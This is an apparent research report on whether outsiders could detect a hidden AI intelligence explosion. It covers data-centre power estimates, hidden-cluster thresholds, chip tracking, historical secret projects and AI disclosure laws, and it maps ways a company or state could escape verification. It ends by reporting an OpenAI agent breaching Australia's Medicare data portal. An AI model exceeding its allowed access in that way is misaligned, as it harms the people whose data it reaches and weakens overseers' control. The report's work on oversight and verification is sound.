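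The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. The researchers calculate the number of chips by dividing the power for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

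About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Bigger mistakes are possible. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another, and it noticed the error only because the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size.

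A data center's computing capacity is harder to estimate than its power. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimated capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip), because Epoch AI had revised its estimate of the mix of chips inside. The power estimate hardly changed, from 199 megawatts to 197.

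404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the figure was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, most of them American, and sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. While so much capacity is missing from the map, a site's absence from it doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding the site.

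Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the company may have been exaggerating its progress or using the term differently. The same check could expose a company that was building more than it admitted, if someone knew where to look.

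### How small a site could escape notice?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a hidden facility must be to avoid detection. They examine whether countries could enforce a treaty limiting AI development, so they assume someone has a strong reason to hide.

| Capacity, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What would give the site away |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Cooling and power equipment on a scale that is difficult to conceal |
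| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Very little, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use similar chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Data centres become easier to spot at around 10 megawatts, because cooling towers are rarely worth their cost below 5 to 10 megawatts. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. An image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure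 rests on this single analysis. They could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the operator were actively hiding the site.

Counting chips gives a much looser limit. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

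The bound rules out very little. A million H100s would have about as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by that measure. If they were all in one place, they would need around a gigawatt, so the power and cooling would probably expose them even if nobody had noticed the chips were missing. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

Someone hiding that many chips would do better to spread them out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips. Training one model across all of them would be slower and more expensive, but probably not by enough to deter a government. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking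 chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the chips.

Small sites will matter more as algorithms improve. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, then a year later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 48 days.

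But an intelligence explosion would need far more computing power than training one good model, because it would also need chips to run experiments and the AI researchers themselves. Two of the sites that Epoch AI associates with Anthropic have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents combined. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would have less than 1% of that, and would have to make up the difference with far better algorithms.

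### Power records, customs data and people

Electricity records might reveal an AI data centre that looks ordinary from above. AI data centres often use as much power at three in the morning as at noon, which few businesses do. This pattern alone wouldn't identify one, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines share it. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, and there are several hundred data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. An investigator would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and an operator with its own power plant might not appear in the records at all. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, though a government can close its airspace to aircraft.

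Customs data can show a country importing many more chips than its known data centres need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests combining these data with bank reports of unusually large purchases. In the early 2010s, one bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. But customs data are little help if a country makes its own chips, and buyers can use shell companies to hide their purchases.

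People may currently be the best source of information about hidden computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check whether a country is following an AI agreement. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and spying. The other three need chip features or monitoring devices that nobody has fully tested. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a small, loyal team. Builders and electricians could expose a secret site, though few of them would know what its chips were for.

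Putting the chips under the sea would hide them from most satellites. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents there, but the expense and delays would be so great that concealment would be the only reason to do it. Maintenance is the main difficulty. When Meta trained one of its Llama models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Repair crews would need ships to reach chips on the seabed. Outsiders might never detect such a site while it was running, but they would have a good chance of detecting it during construction or maintenance. Teague and colleagues think a state would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

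### Seeing the building but not the work

All these methods look for hardware. Baker and colleagues distinguish finding hidden data centres from accounting for how known ones are used, and only the second would expose a secret project at a company whose data centres are already known.

Chips do essentially the same work when an AI research agent plans an experiment or writes code as when a chatbot answers a customer's question. In both cases they run a model that reads text and writes more text, using the same amount of electricity and giving off the same amount of heat. A company could move a quarter of its chips from customers to research agents overnight, and satellite images of the building and its fans would not show the change.

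Satellite images can sometimes show that a building is in use. Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia was operating partly because the moving fans had left coloured smears in an image from August 2026. But the fans run regardless of what the chips are computing, and Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centres for experiments, training and serving customers.

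Training a large model is somewhat more distinctive because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, but outsiders can't see that traffic because it stays on the data centre's internal network. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably identify a workload from its power consumption alone if a state were trying to disguise it.

They consider a limit on communication between chips more promising. Inspectors could let small groups of chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything else. A group of 128 chips could then still answer customers' questions, because text contains little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This might enforce a limit on training, but it would do much less to stop an intelligence explosion, because AIs doing research also communicate mostly in text and could carry on working.

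Outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre, either. Musk's SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Such rental agreements are often secret, and Epoch AI marks some of the owners and users in its data as speculative. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China is using its computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

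### Could outsiders work it out from demand?

In principle, outsiders could estimate a company's total computing power and subtract what its customers use to find how much is left for research. Wasil and colleagues mention that economists have done something similar with China, using electricity consumption to argue that official growth figures were too high. Nobody seems to have developed the idea into a working method for AI companies.

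The closest proposal, compute accounting, depends on inspectors having access. The operator would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check it, for example by rerunning some of the work. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours remained for anything forbidden. Baker and colleagues suggest that power meters inside the building could help confirm the total. An outsider has no register and would have to estimate customers' use from revenue, prices and guesses about how efficiently the models run.

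Outsiders' estimates of how much computing power a company uses for its own purposes would have large errors. Suppose they estimate that a company has a million H100-equivalents, and that this is accurate to within a factor of 1.4. The true number is then between about 710,000 and 1.4 million. Data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, so suppose that the same share of the chips is in use at any time. That would be between 430,000 and 1.1 million. If customers used exactly 300,000 of them, the company could be using between 130,000 and 820,000 for its own purposes.

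If estimates for some sites were too high and others too low, the errors would partly cancel in the total. But a mistake about which chips the company had been buying would skew the estimates for many of its sites in the same direction, and nobody outside the company would know exactly how much computing power its customers used.

Even a perfect estimate of a company's computing power wouldn't show whether an intelligence explosion was under way, because leading companies already use most of theirs internally. According to the leaked letter from Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Anthropic's share was more than 70%. If Anthropic stopped serving customers, its internal use could rise from 70% to 100%, an increase of 43%, which is about as large as the error in estimating a single site's power. If it ran fewer training experiments and more research agents, the total wouldn't change.

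The comparison could still reveal an extreme case. If a company doubled its computing capacity in a year while its sales to customers fell, outsiders would have good reason to ask what the new chips were being used for. The company could reply that it was training a bigger model, and that might be true.

### A company and a state

A private company has little reason to build a secret data centre. It would have to hide billions of dollars of spending from its investors to get the same privacy it already has inside its known buildings. The companies that rent it chips can see how many it has and how much electricity they use, but an increase would look like ordinary growth. If the intelligence explosion came from better software, there might be no increase.

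A state could hide hardware more easily. It can keep permits secret, close airspace, generate its own electricity and punish people who talk. But it would still have to get the chips, and foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for them.

China would face an extra difficulty if it relied on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site uses 170 megawatts to provide the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts. A covert site with chips like Huawei's would therefore have to hide roughly two and a half times as much electricity use and heat for the same computing capacity. Horinger also has only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so a secret site of that size would start far behind the largest American ones.

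A state doesn't need a covert site for a secret AI project either, unless it has promised not to run such a project or fears that an enemy would attack it. Most of the detection studies assume that a treaty restricts AI development. Without such a treaty, a government, like a company, could put a secret project in a publicly known data centre. An American project could rent space at Amazon's or Microsoft's sites, and a Chinese one could use Horinger.

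Nuclear arms control gives some reason to think that hidden facilities can be found. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although undiscovered violations would not be in the record. An earlier system focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq, for example, came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

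Nuclear inspectors could measure a country's nuclear material and check whether any was missing. AI inspectors couldn't detect secret research by counting chips, because every chip would still be in its rack after a month of use.

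## How long have past secret projects stayed secret?

Governments have hidden large weapons programmes from the public for between 3 and 20 years. Google hid two controversial projects for less time, one for about 6 months and the other for about 15, before its staff exposed them. A company might have to hide an intelligence explosion for about a year and a half, which is how long a tenfold speed-up would take according to Chan and colleagues' figures.

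| Secret | People involved | Hidden from | How long | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 485,000, most of whom did not know its purpose | The American public and most of Congress, but not the Soviet government | About 3 years | The US announced it after bombing Hiroshima |
| Size of the Soviet biological weapons programme after 1971 | At least 65,000 | Western governments | 17 to 18 years | A senior scientist defected |
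| The same programme | At least 65,000 | The public | About 20 years | Russia's president admitted it |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Three inventors and an unknown number of colleagues | Outside researchers | 6 years for the idea, 3½ for a practical method | Academics rediscovered it |
| The fact that GCHQ had it first | The same | The public | Almost 28 years | GCHQ published its papers |
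| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers | Ten IBM designers, several consultants and some of the NSA | Outside researchers | About 16 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| Google's part in Project Maven | Unknown | The public and most of Google's staff | About 6 months | Staff talked to reporters |
| Google's Project Dragonfly | A few hundred | The public and most of Google's staff | About 15 months | Staff talked to a reporter |

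The number of people involved is a poor guide to how long a secret lasts. The Soviet programme had about 200 times as many staff as Dragonfly and stayed hidden for more than ten times as long. Secrecy depended much more on what the staff understood and what would happen to them if they talked.

### Half a million workers, few of whom knew

The Manhattan Project employed about one in 250 Americans. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimated the total from hiring records and staff turnover. The more familiar figure of 125,000 is the number employed at the peak in June 1944, which excludes everyone who had already left. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about 20% of construction workers left in an average month.

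Hundreds of thousands of people left the Manhattan Project while it was still secret. Most of them had little to reveal, because the project's leaders had deliberately not told them its purpose, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most.

Even so, the project leaked often. Its official history records more than 1,500 leaks of classified information to unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most were careless talk. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about "the devastating energy contained in minute quantities of Uranium 235", and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. If the workforce averaged 100,000 over the last two years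 of the war and each case involved one worker, about 0.75% of workers leaked something each year. That is about 30 times the highest rate Grimes calculated from later scandals.

The Manhattan Project stayed secret because leaks rarely revealed what it was for. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press ran an article about Los Alamos under the headline "Uncle Sam's Mystery Town Directed by '2nd Einstein'". On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein calls it the worst violation of the voluntary press censorship. Even so, the government did not have to announce the project until almost 17 months later.

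Congress approved $800 million for the bomb in 1944 through an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. But Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, recorded that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions, and that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from constituents. Wellerstein describes the army's work on an atomic super-weapon as something of an "open secret" in Washington, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. These rumours gave people little idea how close the army was to a working bomb.

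The officials guarding the project didn't know how badly they had failed against the Soviet Union. According to an internal history from 1944, prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong. The American public learned of the project only when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Six days later the government released a general technical account, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

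### What missing papers can reveal

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. By 1943 Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

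Any reader could have seen that American scientists were publishing less. A wartime item in TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that *The Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. But it took a specialist to notice that papers on fission in particular were missing, and to understand why.

A lack of papers on a subject suggests secrecy only if people would normally have published some. If papers appear at random, and an average of *m* would normally appear in a given period, the chance that none appears is e^(−m). If five papers normally come out each month, the chance of three months without one is e^(−15), or less than one in three million. But if a company normally publishes one important paper a year on its training methods, the chance of three months without one is e^(−0.25), or 78%. AI companies that already keep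 their best methods secret can hide a discovery without publishing any less than before.

If OpenAI and Anthropic published quarterly updates to the figures they released in November and December 2026, outsiders could learn more from a company's silence. They would notice a missed update at once, but would still have to guess whether the company was hiding a sudden acceleration, protecting a trade secret or embarrassed by slow progress.

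A careful company would also avoid going completely quiet. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let Knoxville newspapers print social notes about employees at nearby Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium. He thought a total ban would only have "tended to attract attention locally", according to a passage from his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*. An AI company could similarly keep publishing minor research and modest model updates while withholding its most important results.

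### A programme ten times larger than anyone thought

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed a treaty banning such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the country could run the programme while bound by the treaty only through decades of deception. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation, as cover. According to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites, and the defence ministry's own facilities probably employed another 15,000. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

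Few of those people could have described the whole programme. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the state classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons because the programme was illegal under international law. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the most important decisions.

Outsiders had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. A Russian-language magazine reported the accident that November, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth only 13 years after the accident. Davis thinks Western governments were also hardly looking. After the US ended its own programme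 in 1969, these governments closed intelligence desks and let their experts retire or move to other work.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated.

As with the Manhattan Project, the foreign governments that discovered the Soviet programme did not tell the public. Britain and the US protested privately to the Soviet government in March 1990, and their leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. A joint British and American team secretly visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992, more than two years after the two governments had learned its true size.

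Defectors established the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme much sooner than its capabilities. Davis writes that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads ready before 1985, while Leitenberg says researchers found no evidence of any such warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in a 2012 history that one reported system for the SS-18 missile never reached testing.

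The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that America was still developing biological weapons years after it had stopped. When four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had used a double agent to spread false reports of a secret programme until 1971, though Leitenberg doubts that these influenced Soviet decisions. An AI company might find it just as hard to prove to a suspicious rival that it wasn't having an intelligence explosion. One visit to its offices would not be enough, since the company could have moved the work elsewhere.

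### Ideas that outsiders discovered again

Cryptographers have kept discoveries secret that took almost no staff or equipment to make. Until 1970, people assumed that two parties had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. That January, James Ellis of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, proved that they could do without one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product to the other party, who uses it to encode a message. An eavesdropper who sees the product can't decode the message without knowing the two primes.

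Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* gives the dates on which outsiders caught up with GCHQ. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, presented the general idea in June 1976, about six years after GCHQ had it. Three researchers at MIT wrote up essentially the same method as Cocks's in April 1977, less than three and a half years after him. Malcolm Williamson, also of GCHQ, wrote up another technique in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published it, though he had thought of it much earlier.

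GCHQ gained little from its head start. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that GCHQ decided his method was too expensive to use. The secret was easy to keep partly because GCHQ had no product based on the method that outsiders could examine.

IBM, by contrast, put its secret into a product that anyone could study. Around 1974 its researchers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. They already knew about differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encodes pairs of messages with a known difference and follows that difference through the cipher. The unknown key drops out of the comparison because the cipher combines it with both messages in the same way:

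(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Here *a* and *b* are parts of the two messages, *k* is part of the key, and ⊕ marks where two strings of bits differ. With enough pairs, an attacker can work out the key. IBM designed DES to resist this attack.

The government published the whole DES cipher but not the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that the reasons would have revealed an attack that works against many ciphers. After talks with the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, IBM's designers kept the reasons secret to protect the country's lead in cryptography. Outsiders noticed the missing explanation, but many suspected that IBM was hiding a weakness in DES. IBM had in fact designed it to resist the attack.

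Some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis appeared in published work in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Researchers had studied DES closely since 1977, but it was built to resist the attack, which made the attack harder to discover by studying it. Biham and Shamir (1993) write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that a newer cipher, FEAL, motivated the first version of their attack. IBM's lead might have been shorter if outside researchers had had a weaker cipher to study earlier.

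### Google's employees in 2018

Google was less successful at keeping its work quiet. In the autumn of 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon had announced Maven, but Google had not announced its part. News of Google's involvement spread on an internal mailing list, and the technology site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

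Google's Dragonfly was a search engine for China that would have blocked results the Chinese government disliked. The Intercept revealed it in August 2018 and reported that work had begun in spring 2017, more than a year earlier. Google had tried to restrict the information, and only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees knew about the project. In 2019 the company told the US Senate that it had ended the project.

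Both secrets came out because employees objected to the work. They risked losing their jobs but not going to a Soviet prison, and Google couldn't appeal to wartime loyalty as Groves could. According to the Manhattan Project's official history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. The project's investigators usually reprimanded staff who broke the rules and warned them about the Espionage Act.

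### Why some secrets lasted longer

Among these cases, the projects with government support stayed secret longest. That includes IBM's, even though IBM was a private company. Its designers apparently had little reason to object, since the government gave them a national security reason for silence and they could go on working in cryptography without revealing what they knew. With so few cases, though, it's hard to separate the effects of punishment, patriotism and small teams.

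Commercial pressure did not force IBM to reveal its method either, because IBM could supply customers with a cipher that worked without explaining how it had chosen the details. A company could likewise sell models improved by a secret training method without describing the method or saying how much faster its research was going.

Only outside researchers working on the same problem discovered the cryptographers' secret ideas without an insider's help. They took between three months and 16 years, depending on the idea and on whether one counts from its discovery or its first write-up. But they learned nothing about the people who had discovered the ideas first. Diffie and Hellman did not know about GCHQ's work when they published theirs, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that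 GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997, when it began posting its old papers online. Ellis had written his history ten years earlier, and he died in 1997.

### The secrets that never came out

Like Grimes's three scandals, the cases in the table include only secrets that came out. Suppose half of all secret projects come out after five years and the other half never do. A historian who studied only the known cases would conclude that secrets last five years, even though half of them are never revealed.

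The record of secret cryptography is especially misleading. According to Ellis, agencies normally release such work only after showing that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". His own account leaves out any technique that wasn't already public. The declassified cases are therefore mostly ideas that outsiders had already found. If GCHQ had an idea in 1973 that nobody has rediscovered, the agency would still have a reason to keep it secret, and the idea would be missing from any table like the one above.

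A few cases suggest that some secrets may still not have come out. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of, and he refused to say. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the NSA has sometimes claimed to have invented public-key cryptography independently, but outsiders don't know whether it did. Three Russian military laboratories from the Soviet biological weapons programme were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and Russia again denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

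Fame biases the record in the other direction. Historians write about the Manhattan Project partly because it stayed secret for so long and on such a scale. They seldom write about a company whose confidential plan reached a newspaper after two weeks. The known cases therefore probably understate how often secrets never come out, and overstate how long a secret typically lasts when it does come out.

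### Comparing an AI company

An AI company could run an intelligence explosion with a team as small as IBM's if AI systems did most of the research. It would still need hardware on an industrial scale, as the Manhattan Project did. Neighbours and local journalists knew that the project's Oak Ridge site existed but not what it was for. An AI company would have better cover, because people already expect it to train models in its own data centres. It would also have real customers, so it wouldn't need to create a civilian business as a disguise, as Biopreparat did.

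The company's secret would be most likely to leak through its employees. Anthropic and OpenAI can fire people who talk but can't imprison them, and by November 2026 people in and around both companies had already spoken to Mills about unreleased models. Neither of Google's secrets lasted a year and a half, which is how long a tenfold speed-up might take. But Google's role in Maven stayed secret for more than four months, long enough for a four-month explosion to finish.

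Employees may be more willing to keep quiet if the government asks them to. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret AI project to tell the White House, and officials could then give employees the same national security reason that kept IBM's designers silent for 18 years. If only a few dozen people knew how fast the research was going, and all were willing to keep it secret, little in the historical record suggests that one of them would talk within 18 months. Alexandra Levy, a historian quoted by Scientific American, finds it hard to imagine a project as large as the Manhattan Project staying secret for long with the internet and social media. But China's secret lithography project stayed out of the press for most of 2025, and a few dozen AI researchers is a much smaller group than Levy had in mind.

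Rivals are more likely to catch up with an AI company than academics were to catch up with GCHQ in the early 1970s. They have thousands of researchers and have usually matched a new kind of model within months of its release. But they could catch up without learning that they had been behind. A company that started an intelligence explosion a year after a secretive competitor could announce it believing that it was first.

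## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

None of the main disclosure laws requires a developer to tell the public how fast its unreleased models are improving. As of December 2026, California receives confidential summaries of the risks these models pose, and the European Union may learn that a model exists while its developer is still training it. The US government can examine some models before release if their developers agree. Most of what outsiders know about the pace of research inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes from figures the companies chose to publish and from METR's assessment, which Anthropic volunteered for.

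### What the law reveals

| Rule | Who receives the information | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The company's general safety framework, but not its summaries of internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much as in California | The framework, and a yearly report from the office |
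| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Within two weeks of the company knowing that a model will pass a compute threshold | A list of the models covered |
| EU code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | By the time of release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Summaries, where they help to manage the risks |
| US securities law | Investors | Every quarter, and within four business days of certain events | Nearly everything the company files |

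California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", defined as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a company must publish a report on each frontier model it releases. For models it keeps internal, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using them. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so reporters can't use a records request to get them.

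A summary might reveal very little about an intelligence explosion. SB 53 covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose research had sped up tenfold could honestly report that it thought such an incident unlikely and never mention the speed-up. METR judged Anthropic's risk of catastrophe to be low even though it thought the company might have crossed its own threshold for faster research.

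The compute threshold leaves a bigger gap. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so they may not legally be frontier models. If he is also right that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever crossing the threshold, an entire software explosion could take place below it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

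SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The main difference for a hidden project is that companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

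The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and a company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass that threshold, so European officials could hear about a model months before its release. But the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market and exempts research and development before that point, so a company that meant to keep a model internal would probably not have to report it.

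Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, which is a voluntary way of complying with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models when they release it. They must consider whether the model could automate AI research, and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest level of risk their models have reached. An honest estimate would be a useful warning of an intelligence explosion, but the company can keep it from the public.

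Securities law is the only one of these regimes designed to inform everybody. Since its stock market listing in November, Anthropic has had to publish regular reports on its business. It may not mislead investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, which would surely include an intelligence explosion. However, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence is not fraud under the main rule against misleading investors. The rule does cover half-truths, in which a company omits something that changes the meaning of what it said.

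A listed company would therefore be safer saying nothing about its pace than publishing a reassuring but incomplete statement. If Anthropic repeated the wording of its August risk report, which left out how close its private estimate was to a twofold speed-up, an investor could now ask a court whether that wording was misleading. Keeping an intelligence explosion secret would not be illegal, but insiders would have to stop trading the company's shares while they knew about it, and the company would have to disclose it before selling new shares.

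### What Washington gets to see

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice, given the forced withdrawal of Fable that month.

The order ties access to a release date, which is a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion. If the order had applied before Fable's release and officials had relied on it alone, they would have got access on 10 May, thirty days before the release and about two and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. They would never have seen the stronger model that Anthropic described in August and planned to use only internally, because it had no release date.

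The public knows even less about what officials have learned. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials might be getting much more or much less information than the order describes.

Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence favours placing independent evaluators inside companies, and that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could leave a foreign government better informed about an accident than the American public, much as happened with the atomic bomb.

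Congress was considering stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
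- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would do most to expose a hidden intelligence explosion, since its evaluators would not have to wait for a release. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, which is about as long as a tenfold speed-up might take.

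None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

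### A breach in June, a warning in September

Governments may not find out quickly even when an AI system breaks into their own computers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

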